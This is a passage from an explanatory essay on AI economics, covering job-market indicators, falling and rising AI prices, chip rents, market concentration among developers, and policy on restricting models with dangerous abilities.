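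Some of the patient camp's evidence has quickly become dated. Tawil also cites ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on it with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel, whom Tawil cites on AI's inability to learn on the job, has since shortened his forecast considerably. The argument about reorganising firms has held up better because it does not depend on what models can do.

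Optimists expect AI to create more jobs than it removes. They think cheaper services and richer customers will raise demand for workers, and that new kinds of business will need staff. Finnish firms that adopted industrial automation between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 percent, largely by making new products. But hand-weavers lost jobs and pay when mechanical looms spread. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks markets will produce enough jobs on their own, while the economists David Autor and Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the payroll study, think the outcome depends on how society uses AI and trains workers.

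Total employment so far fits the patient camp's forecast, though the alarmed camp can cite data on young workers. The excited camp has less evidence, because exposure scores cover existing tasks and largely miss new kinds of work. Tawil notes that more than one camp could be right at different times, for example if a technical breakthrough suddenly sped up slow adoption.

### What to watch over the next two years

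Slow and fast transitions would both begin with fewer junior hires. They should look different once the effect either spreads to other workers or stops growing. No study sets exact thresholds, so those in the last column are rough.

| What to watch | Latest evidence | Slow transition | Start of a fast one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap at ages 22 to 25 | 19%, up 4 points in 11 months | Levels off or widens at the same pace | Widens by 10 points or more in a year |
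| Workers over 30 in exposed jobs | No comparable gap | No lasting gap | A gap opens and grows |
| Departures and layoffs in exposed jobs | Falling since 2022 | Stay low | Layoffs rise faster than in other jobs |
| White-collar employment | Down 19,000 a month since April 2023 | Steadies as interest rates fall | Falls by 100,000 a month while output grows |
| Growth in labour productivity | 0.8% a year in one recent quarter | Stays near its usual rate | Stays above 3% a year |

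The productivity figures come from the Canadian bank RBC, which considers it too early to say that AI has permanently changed the job market. It notes that productivity grew by more than 3 percent a year when computers and the internet were spreading. Reaching that rate again would be strong evidence that AI was changing how much the economy produces, not only whom firms hire.

A recession would also raise layoffs, so layoffs alone would be weak evidence that AI was replacing workers. In an ordinary recession, sales fall along with jobs, and builders and shops cut staff too. If AI were the cause, office employers would cut experienced staff while their output kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* publishes monthly ADP figures by age and exposure to AI, so a gap between more and less exposed workers in their thirties could appear there well before national unemployment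 rose.

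## Why AI gets cheaper while the best AI costs more

How widely people can share in AI depends partly on what it costs to use. "The price of AI" can mean at least three things, which can move in different directions. In 2026, businesses paid about half as much per token in October as at the year's peak, while the chips that produce those tokens became more expensive to rent. The cost of running the best model on a hard problem had also been rising for some time.

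### Three prices

The price per token is what a developer charges for each unit of text a model reads or writes. The price per task at a fixed quality is the cost of doing a job to a set standard, such as a contract review as good as last year's best. The price per task at the frontier is the cost of doing the same job with the best model currently for sale.

Suppose a law office pays for contract reviews by the token. Over a year, the price per token falls tenfold. A new model also comes out that looks up past cases, drafts alternative clauses and checks its own work, using twenty times as many tokens per review.

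| | Price per million tokens | Tokens per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, first year | $10 | 50,000 | $0.50 |
| Same quality, a year later | $1 | 50,000 | $0.05 |
| Best model, a year later | $1 | 1,000,000 | $1.00 |

Review at last year's standard now costs an office a tenth of what it did, but an office that insists on the best review pays twice as much as before.

Real bills follow a similar pattern. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), the average request in October carried about 3,500 tokens if it came from an account that behaves like a person and 86,200 if it came from an agent, because agents send earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. In the week of 9 November, agents paid $0.12 per million tokens and people paid $0.41. Together, these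 figures imply that an agent's request cost about one cent, roughly seven times as much as a person's, although each token was 70 percent cheaper.

### How fast a given score gets cheaper

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cost of running AI models on three tests: GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions; AIME, a set of mock papers for an American mathematics competition; and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used, from Epoch AI's records, by the lowest token price available at the time, from archived copies of the price-comparison site Artificial Analysis. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. There are 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA-Diamond, but only 21 prices on SWE-bench Verified.

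They then fitted this equation to each test:

log(price) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × logit(score) + *β*₂ × time.

Price here is the cost of running the whole test. The logit, log(score/(1 − score)), stretches the scale near its ends, so a rise from 90 to 95 percent counts for as much as a rise from 50 to 68. The key coefficient, *β*₂, is the yearly change in the logarithm of price for models with the same score. A value of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of *e*^1.67, or 5.3, each year. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had already beaten on both price and score, since a customer who cared only about those two things would never choose it.

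On this basis, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA, 11.7 on AIME and 4.7 on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench estimate is so imprecise that prices there may not have fallen. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the factors were only 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6. Prices fell faster for high scores than for low ones, by a factor of 31 a year in the top band of GPQA scores and 1.7 in the bottom band.

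Epoch AI researchers had earlier estimated that prices were falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. They compared prices per token, which left out the growing number of tokens that newer models use. Their data also started a year earlier, in April 2023, when the market was new and prices may have been falling unusually fast.

Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models to find out why prices fell. Any company with chips can run these models, so nobody can charge much more than the hardware costs, and falling prices should mostly reflect better technology. On the two tests with enough data, open-weight prices fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year. The researchers assumed that hardware gets 30 percent cheaper each year and attributed the rest of the decline to better algorithms, a broad category that includes better training data and smaller models trained to imitate larger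 ones. The difference between the price declines for all models and for open-weight ones gives a rough estimate of how much competition lowered prices by thinning sellers' margins.

| Yearly fall in price, as a factor | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| All three multiplied together | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The figure for algorithms is the steadiest of the three, though it is what remains after accounting for the other two, so it includes any error in them. The study's hardware source reports a 30 percent yearly gain in performance per dollar, which is a price fall of only 23 percent, and using that would raise the algorithm figure to about 3.5. The competition figure is the least certain because the margins of error on the estimates behind it overlap. Competition is also the least likely of the three to keep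 lowering prices, because sellers can cut high profit margins only once and then have to find cheaper ways to run the models.

Even a 4.6-fold fall each year is much faster than the 22 percent a year that Aghion and Bunel assumed when they argued that Acemoglu had underestimated AI's effect on productivity. If running the model were the main cost of automating a task, many more tasks would become worth automating within a few years than either estimate allows for. For many firms, though, connecting the model to their systems and checking its work cost more, and those costs don't fall with the price of tokens.

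By contrast, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. Each test had only a handful of record-holders, so the evidence that the cost rose is much stronger than the estimate of how fast. Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have risen if the cost of running each test had stayed the same. Progress would have been about half as fast on GPQA, 15 percent slower on AIME and 19 percent slower on SWE-bench. Higher spending per answer therefore explains much of the apparent progress in answering science questions, but not most of the progress in mathematics and programming.

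### Whether high running costs will last

Many recent gains have come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer gives a model problems with checkable answers and rewards it for solving them. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and customers pay for the reasoning tokens as well as the answer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that most of the benefit comes from the longer reasoning, so the cost of using the best models will have to keep rising. He compared two lines on a chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computing power to answer questions raised the model's score on the AIME math exam from around 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from around 33 to 66 percent. The reinforcement learning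 line is half as steep, so matching the larger gain would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much training. Developers could manage such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of their budgets, but Ord expects them to become impractical soon. Further gains would then require models to reason even longer.

Developers can spread the cost of training a model over all its users, but they pay the cost of answering again for each task. A $1 billion training run adds 10 cents to each task if the model does 10 billion of them, or 1 cent if it does 100 billion. If each task also needs $1 of computing, that cost stays the same however many people use the model.

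The main reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often have high running costs at first but thinks those costs soon fall. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost was about a third of what it had been eight months earlier, equivalent to a fivefold fall per year. For AI in general, Epoch AI roughly estimates a fall of 5 to 10 times a year. If rebuilding a complex piece of economic software costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it, the price after two years would be $2,000 at the slower rate and $500 at the faster rate.

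Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, which rests on slopes read from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better training methods could also make the slope steeper. In an experiment much smaller than OpenAI's, scores rose more than twice as steeply with one reinforcement learning method as with another.

Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of running the best current model, while Epoch AI looks at the cost of matching a standard that some model has already met. Both trends appear in Gundlach and colleagues' data. Their real disagreement is over whether reinforcement learning must make models expensive to run, and here the data support Epoch AI. Developers have used reinforcement learning most in mathematics and programming, yet scores in those subjects depended less on higher spending than scores in science did. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the training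 may have improved the models without making each answer more expensive.

Epoch AI's own caveats weaken the optimistic case somewhat. A small model trained to imitate a large one tends to do well on tests but worse on unfamiliar tasks, so the price of a given test score may fall faster than the price of reliable work. There is probably a minimum size below which a model can't handle varied tasks.

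Higher costs may also come with longer tasks. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that forecasters extrapolate the length of the tasks agents can complete without asking what those tasks cost. If next year's best agent costs three times as much but finishes tasks that would take a person three times as long, its cost relative to hiring a person stays the same. If its cost rises faster than the length of its tasks, people become the cheaper option at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues' tests can't show which is happening, because each test used the same questions throughout.

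### Token prices and chip rents in 2026

No single token price covers the whole market, but the main indexes fell together. The data company Silicon Data's index, which weights each model by how much people use it, peaked at $2.07 per million tokens in late May and was below $1 by October (Phillips, 2026, *The AI boom has a new complication*). By early November it was $0.89, according to 中财网's *LLM支出指数周降7% 成本拐点显现 AI算力需求持续攀升* (2026). Ramp, a corporate-spending company, tracks what firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and its index fell 48 percent between late February and October.

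Chip rents rose over the same summer and autumn. Renting Nvidia's B200 chip at short notice cost 28 percent more in November than in May, according to Silicon Data figures reported in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Twelve-month contracts cost 22 percent more, and 24-month contracts 14 percent more. Rents for older chips rose less.

Token prices fell partly because developers cut them. The average price also fell because customers moved routine work to cheaper models and because agents re-read the same material many times. Providers can store what a model has already read, and on OpenRouter a stored token costs about an eighth as much as a fresh one. The average can therefore drop even if no seller changes a price. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked the list prices of 374 models on the site that month and found 129 cuts and 123 increases, while 83 percent of the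 models kept the same price throughout. The count gives a little-used model the same weight as a popular one, but it suggests that changes in what people bought mattered more than price cuts that month.

EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid token use rose 79 percent from October to November, while the average price fell 39 percent and spending rose 8 percent. The figures are consistent with each other, since 1.79 × 0.61 is about 1.09, but the article doesn't name a source. The data may come from OpenRouter, because the article singles out Tencent's Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017, which were the two most used models on OpenRouter at the end of the month.

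OpenRouter's own comparison gives different figures. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid token use was 39 percent higher in the latest four weeks than in the previous four, while spending was flat, which implies that the average price fell about 28 percent. The two comparisons may cover different periods, but both show use growing much faster than spending. Only OpenRouter's can be traced to a source, and it leaves out subscriptions and direct purchases from developers.

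Flat spending was new. In the nineteenth century the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal led people to burn more of it, and investors expected the same of AI. As late as June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had dropped more than 90 percent since 2023. OpenRouter measures the effect with a price elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which token use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. When the elasticity is above 1, a price cut raises total spending. It was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. That is still well above zero, although *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to it. Customers still use more AI when prices fall, but now only about enough more to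 keep their bills the same.

Phillips (2026) concludes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI companies charge less than their costs and that the gap is growing. The two indexes alone aren't enough to establish that. With token prices down 57 percent and chip rents up 28 percent, a chip would have to produce about three times as many tokens an hour as in May to earn the same margin. At the pace Gundlach and colleagues found, better algorithms would multiply output by about 1.8 in six months. Stored tokens and smaller models need much less chip time and could make up the rest, but the companies don't publish the figures needed to check.

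### Subscriptions and cheaper models

Most people who use AI don't pay by the token. They use a free service or pay a fixed monthly fee, and the developer loses money on anyone whose use costs more than that. Suppose the fee is $20 and a million tokens cost the developer $1 to process. The fee covers 20 million tokens, which is about 5,700 requests of the size people typically send, or about 230 requests from an agent. On OpenRouter, an agent's requests are typically 8.5 seconds apart. At that pace, a subscriber's agent would use up the month's fee in about half an hour.

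A developer can afford this while most subscribers use little, or while investors are willing to fund growth. Phillips describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting a price war for market share. When the price war ends, or when more subscribers start using agents, a company can raise the fee, tighten the limits or charge heavy users by the token. A subscription price below cost is therefore a poor guide to the service's price in two years.

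Cheap models are a firmer basis for low prices because they need less computing. Tencent released Hy4 Flash on 16 November. It uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters for each token, and Tencent charges 0.5 yuan (about 7 US cents) per million tokens read and 2 yuan per million written, according to 宋 (2026), in *是美国的11.9倍！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%*. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released the same week, starts at $3 per million tokens read, roughly forty times as much.

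"You can use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done," Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, told Phillips. Customer service is one example, since a chatbot that handles refunds doesn't need the best model. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that customer service's share of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

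Businesses still spend most of their AI money on the best models. The most advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 69.5 percent of spending in October, slightly more than in September. On OpenRouter, open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in late November, but closed models accounted for nearly three quarters of spending, which implies that they cost about ten times as much per token. Customers evidently think the closed models are worth the higher price for some work.

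### Chips, power and local votes

Better algorithms can reach every customer in a day, but adding computing capacity requires factories, power lines and permission to build. Chip rental prices have risen, which suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. Prices have risen less for long contracts than for short ones, so companies signing long contracts may expect the shortage to ease within two years.

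Money is plentiful for now. The largest American cloud companies are on course to invest about $800 billion this year, although higher interest rates are making borrowing more expensive. Power is harder to obtain quickly. 中财网 counts ten AI data centres of about a gigawatt each under construction. The grid has to deliver roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor to each site.

Local opposition can also block data centres. On 3 November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. A local ban mostly moves a project elsewhere, which delays it and makes it more expensive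 but doesn't permanently reduce capacity. If bans became common near good grid connections, they would start to limit total capacity.

These limits would probably slow the fall in the price of ordinary tasks, but not stop it. If B200 rents kept rising at the pace of the past six months, they would rise 64 percent in a year. Algorithms that cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3.2 a year would still roughly halve the price of that result. Users of the best models get no such saving, because they need more computing each year and pay more for each hour of it.

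### When waiting a year is enough

With prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year, a job that costs $100 today should cost $10 to $20 in a year. Someone who values the job at $50 can reasonably wait, but someone who values it at $150 should buy now, since waiting means going without it for a year. Waiting works for most uses of AI that matter to households and small businesses, such as translation, tutoring, routine legal documents and bookkeeping. A school that is always a year behind still gets a better AI tutor every year, and its pupils lose little from richer schools having an even better one.

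The length of the wait depends on the task. On the AIME mathematics test, Gundlach and colleagues found that within about three months, a model costing $0.10 to run could match results that had previously cost $1.00. On the GPQA science test, the scores achievable on a small budget had levelled off by late 2025. A user who needs careful scientific answers may therefore wait longer than one who needs calculations, and some users, such as a patient who needs a diagnosis this month, cannot wait.

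Waiting for prices to fall works worst for those who need a better model than their rivals have. A hospital may use AI to find weaknesses in its software before criminals do. If the criminals have this year's best model and the hospital has last year's, the criminals may find holes that the hospital's model misses. Next year the hospital will be able to afford the model that would have protected it, but by then the criminals will be using a newer one. Opposing sides in a lawsuit, traders in the same market and rival armies are in a similar position. They need the best model available, and the price of using it rose at least threefold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' data. After two years at that rate, keeping up would cost at least nine times as much per task.

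Gundlach and colleagues warn that if this continues, only organisations with large budgets may be able to use the best models. The disadvantage for others could also outlast the year's wait. A company that uses the best model for research may make discoveries, win patents or build a still better model before its competitors can afford the one it started with, and cheap access later would not erase that lead.

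## Why advanced AI is built by a few companies

The organisations that build the strongest models are best placed to use them every day. Few organisations build such models, mainly because a developer has to spend a great deal before earning anything from the model.

### Training costs and the number of customers

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into three: a large sum to train a general model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each field of use, and a small amount each time someone uses it. Only the last depends on the number of customers.

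Suppose training costs $2 billion, the model stays competitive for one year, and serving one customer for that year costs $40. With *N* customers, the average cost per customer is

$2 billion / *N* + $40.

| Customers | Training cost per customer | Serving cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | $200 | $40 | $240 |
| 100 million | $20 | $40 | $60 |
| 1 billion | $2 | $40 | $42 |

At a price of $60 a year, the largest developer makes a profit of $18 billion, the middle one breaks even and the smallest loses $1.8 billion, even if their models are equally good. The first tenfold increase in customers lowers the cost per customer by $180, while the second lowers it by only $18. Several large developers can therefore survive in a market like this, but small ones can't.

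The number of developers the market can support depends on how much it costs to train a model. If 300 million people will each pay $60, they bring in $6 billion more than it costs to serve them, enough to train three models at $2 billion each. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier models has roughly tripled each year. After one year of such growth, training a model costs $6 billion, and the same customers can support only one developer. For all three to survive, the money left after serving customers has to triple as well.

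In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. At least one developer, Anthropic, has since increased its quarterly revenue from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

Entering the field costs far more than one training run. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025. About half went to research and training and half to serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That split suggests a research bill of about $8 billion. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026. Larger companies save nothing on the computing used to serve customers, so their advantage shrinks as models reason for longer and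 each answer takes more computing.

### Chips, people, data and partners

AI chips are scarce, and newcomers have to compete for them with very large buyers. Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, gets about half of its data-centre revenue from four or five customers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Buyers who can commit years ahead also pay less for computing. Anthropic told investors that computing bought on short contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year deals, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

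Skilled researchers tend to join companies that have the chips they need for experiments and already employ other good researchers. Training new experts takes years, so an entrant usually has to hire people away from the leaders at a premium. Korinek and Vipra report that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, which leaves fewer people to teach the next generation. When Meta tried to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to top researchers and offered them enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

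Data helps companies that already run large platforms. Google and Meta train models on material from their own services, while 79 percent of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software by 2024. Records of how customers use a chatbot also help train models, but Korinek and Vipra don't consider them the main source of better models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that such data can favour the company that is behind if each extra batch improves a model much less than the last.

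Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, are closely tied to AI developers. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, rent it chips and offer its models to their own customers, though Google also sells a competing model. Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and Korinek and Vipra warned that it could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. That danger has faded, since OpenAI now also rents from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, but OpenAI still depends on a few suppliers, some of which compete with it.

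A developer can also use its best model to build the next one, so a small lead may grow. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, concludes that this approach is the company's core business plan. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

### How concentrated each layer is

Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and who uses them in its later data. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for cloud services. The Nvidia figure comes from *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

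| Layer | Companies | Combined share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | Nvidia | 90% | 2023 | OECD |
| Cloud services of all kinds | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 67% | Second quarter of 2026 | Haranas |
| Owning AI computing power | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | 71% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Owning AI computing power | All Chinese companies | Just over 5% | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
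| Using AI computing power | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Probably under half | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |

The Nvidia figure leaves out chips Google designs for itself. By the end of 2025, these provided almost a fifth of all AI computing power sold, so Nvidia's share of the total was probably below 80 percent. Manufacturing is at least as concentrated as design. Korinek and Vipra found near-monopolies at several steps of production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and Google, and it relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits.

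The leading cloud providers have stayed the same, but their market shares have shifted. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while Amazon lost three. Anthropic and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, entered the top ten for the first time.

Ownership of AI computing power is becoming more concentrated. The five American giants' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, and Google alone now holds about a quarter of the total. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even so, it is strikingly low, given that China and the United States together produce nearly all frontier models.

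No developer dominates the use of computing power. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia H100 chips, were 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for xAI. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI.

Revenue shares are harder to compare. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which was reselling OpenAI's models, together took 69 percent of spending on generative AI. Anthropic has grown a lot since then, but it and OpenAI have counted sales through cloud companies differently, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a customer spent $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic recorded $100 of revenue and then paid Amazon. Before 2026, if a customer spent $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft, OpenAI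 recorded only $20. A simple comparison of their accounts from those years would therefore exaggerate Anthropic's share.

A high market share doesn't prove that a company can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence*, the study of supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that companies may have won more customers by being efficient. Market power also depends on whether customers can leave and new suppliers can enter.

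### What the leading companies spend

For 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent company) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, as Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. That is up to $740 billion in total, mostly for data centres and the equipment in them. As recently as June, the OECD cited a forecast of $660 billion for the five largest American technology companies, up from $400 billion in 2025. Few other companies have profits large enough to fund such spending, which Epoch AI estimates now takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading it.

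Anthropic has no rich parent company, so it has to make large spending commitments of its own. In an updated filing on 2 November 2026, it disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Only $70 billion falls due in the next 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The total excludes a further $150 to $175 billion of expected computing payments, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). If its growth stalled, Anthropic would have to keep paying for data centres it could not fill, unless it could rent them to someone else.

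| Anthropic, billions of dollars | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, but $21.9 billion of that reflects non-cash changes in the value of convertible notes and other financing. The operating loss is a better guide to the business, though it includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

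Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, according to the research firm Sacra, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter. That spending includes research as well as serving customers, so Anthropic's loss doesn't come from selling answers for less than the computing needed to produce them.

### Whether one company will win

Korinek and Vipra compare AI with search engines and social networks. Those markets also began with many companies losing money, until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits, a process the economists call tipping. Large fixed costs and customers' reluctance to change supplier push AI the same way. AI mostly lacks the network effect that helped social networks, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. Another force in AI may be stronger. The leader could pull further ahead if its own models speed up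 its research enough.

Their own experience is a reason for caution about such predictions. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4. In head-to-head tests on real requests, users would have preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58 percent of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of nearly identical products undercut each other until the price falls to the cost of serving one more customer. In the earlier example, the price would fall to $40 and every developer would lose the whole $2 billion it spent on training.

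The market still looked competitive in 2026. The OECD tracks which models offer the best quality at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with at least one such model rose from two to eight, and a model typically stays among them for only a few months. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, about a tenth of the growth it would otherwise have had.

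Switching is often easy too. A company that sends contracts to one model can usually send them to another by changing a few lines of software, or none if it buys through OpenRouter. Switching gets harder once an agent has access to the company's records and staff have built their routines around the agent. The OECD also expects security worries to make switching harder, since customers may prefer to buy AI and the security for it from one large supplier.

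Losses are weaker evidence against monopoly than price cuts or close rivals. In Korinek and Vipra's comparison, companies lose money because they hope to be among the survivors. Anthropic's operating loss was also due mainly to expensive computing and the donation programme, so it is weak evidence of how hard rivals are pushing prices down.

The industry already shows signs of consolidation. Korinek and Vipra cited xAI, which reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. But in 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre with computing power equal to about 300,000 H100 chips. Epoch AI puts the price of the deal, which also includes part of a second site, at up to $15 billion a year. xAI is expanding the second site, so it hasn't stopped competing, but a competitor now uses part of its capacity.

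OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, the two start at 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can continue for long, because the world would have to build chips and data centres at an ever faster rate. Even in this projection, two companies rather than one come to use most of the world's AI chips. The evidence so far suggests a market with a handful of large developers. A lasting monopoly would probably require one of them to get much more out of AI research than the others.

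### Models that developers don't release

Comparisons of models on sale can miss such a lead, because developers also have stronger models they haven't released. A developer trains a model, tests it and lets its own staff use it before customers can. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes reviewing a model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, with results from an internal Claude model. One described a new attack, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026).

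A developer may hold a model back because it has safety concerns, because it lacks the chips to serve the model to millions of people, or because it wants to keep a useful research tool from its rivals. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters most, because all three lead to the same delay.

A developer can also release a model to selected customers. Early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 gave companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley an advantage over their competitors. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large companies that are already strong in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity or finance.

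### Restricting dangerous abilities or spreading them

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in widely used software. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, criminals and software makers start looking on the same day. A criminal needs to find only one flaw, while software makers have to find and fix them all, then get customers to install the fixes. Giving software makers access first gives them time to do this.

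The risk of a disaster also rises with the number of users. As an invented example, if each of 10,000 organisations had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster with the model in a year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10 percent. With 50 organisations, it would be 0.05 percent. The same reasoning applies to any harm that a single user can cause. Korinek and Vipra, who generally favour more competition, accept that if AI becomes dangerous enough, society may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market. They also warn that competition can lead developers to cut corners on safety.

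One argument for spreading access is that a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software needs protection as much as a bank does, but is less likely to be on a developer's list of approved users. The developer also profits from drawing up the list, because it can favour good customers and leave out competitors. Restriction may not last long, either. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If that gap holds for dangerous abilities too, attackers will have a comparable model about four months later, and anyone still not on the list will have had no time to prepare.

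The two arguments can be partly reconciled for a model that finds software flaws. Restricting it for a few months does the most good if the developer uses that time to reach as many defenders as possible, including small ones, and sets a date for wider release. This compromise does not work for every ability. A model that could help design a new biological weapon might have to stay restricted indefinitely, because no software update can protect people from such a weapon.

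The ability to do AI research is an even harder case, because keeping it inside one company protects the public from misuse by others but widens that company's lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will not slow the development of more capable models alone, and that the whole industry would have to slow down together. A company with close rivals may lose customers and investors if it holds back alone. A company far ahead of its rivals could wait with less risk, but competition would no longer limit what it did with its lead.

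## How ownership of AI could concentrate income and political power

The income an AI model creates can go to its developer as profit, to owners of capital in general as a return on chips, buildings and power stations, or to customers as lower prices. The company that builds the best model therefore may not receive most of the income from it.

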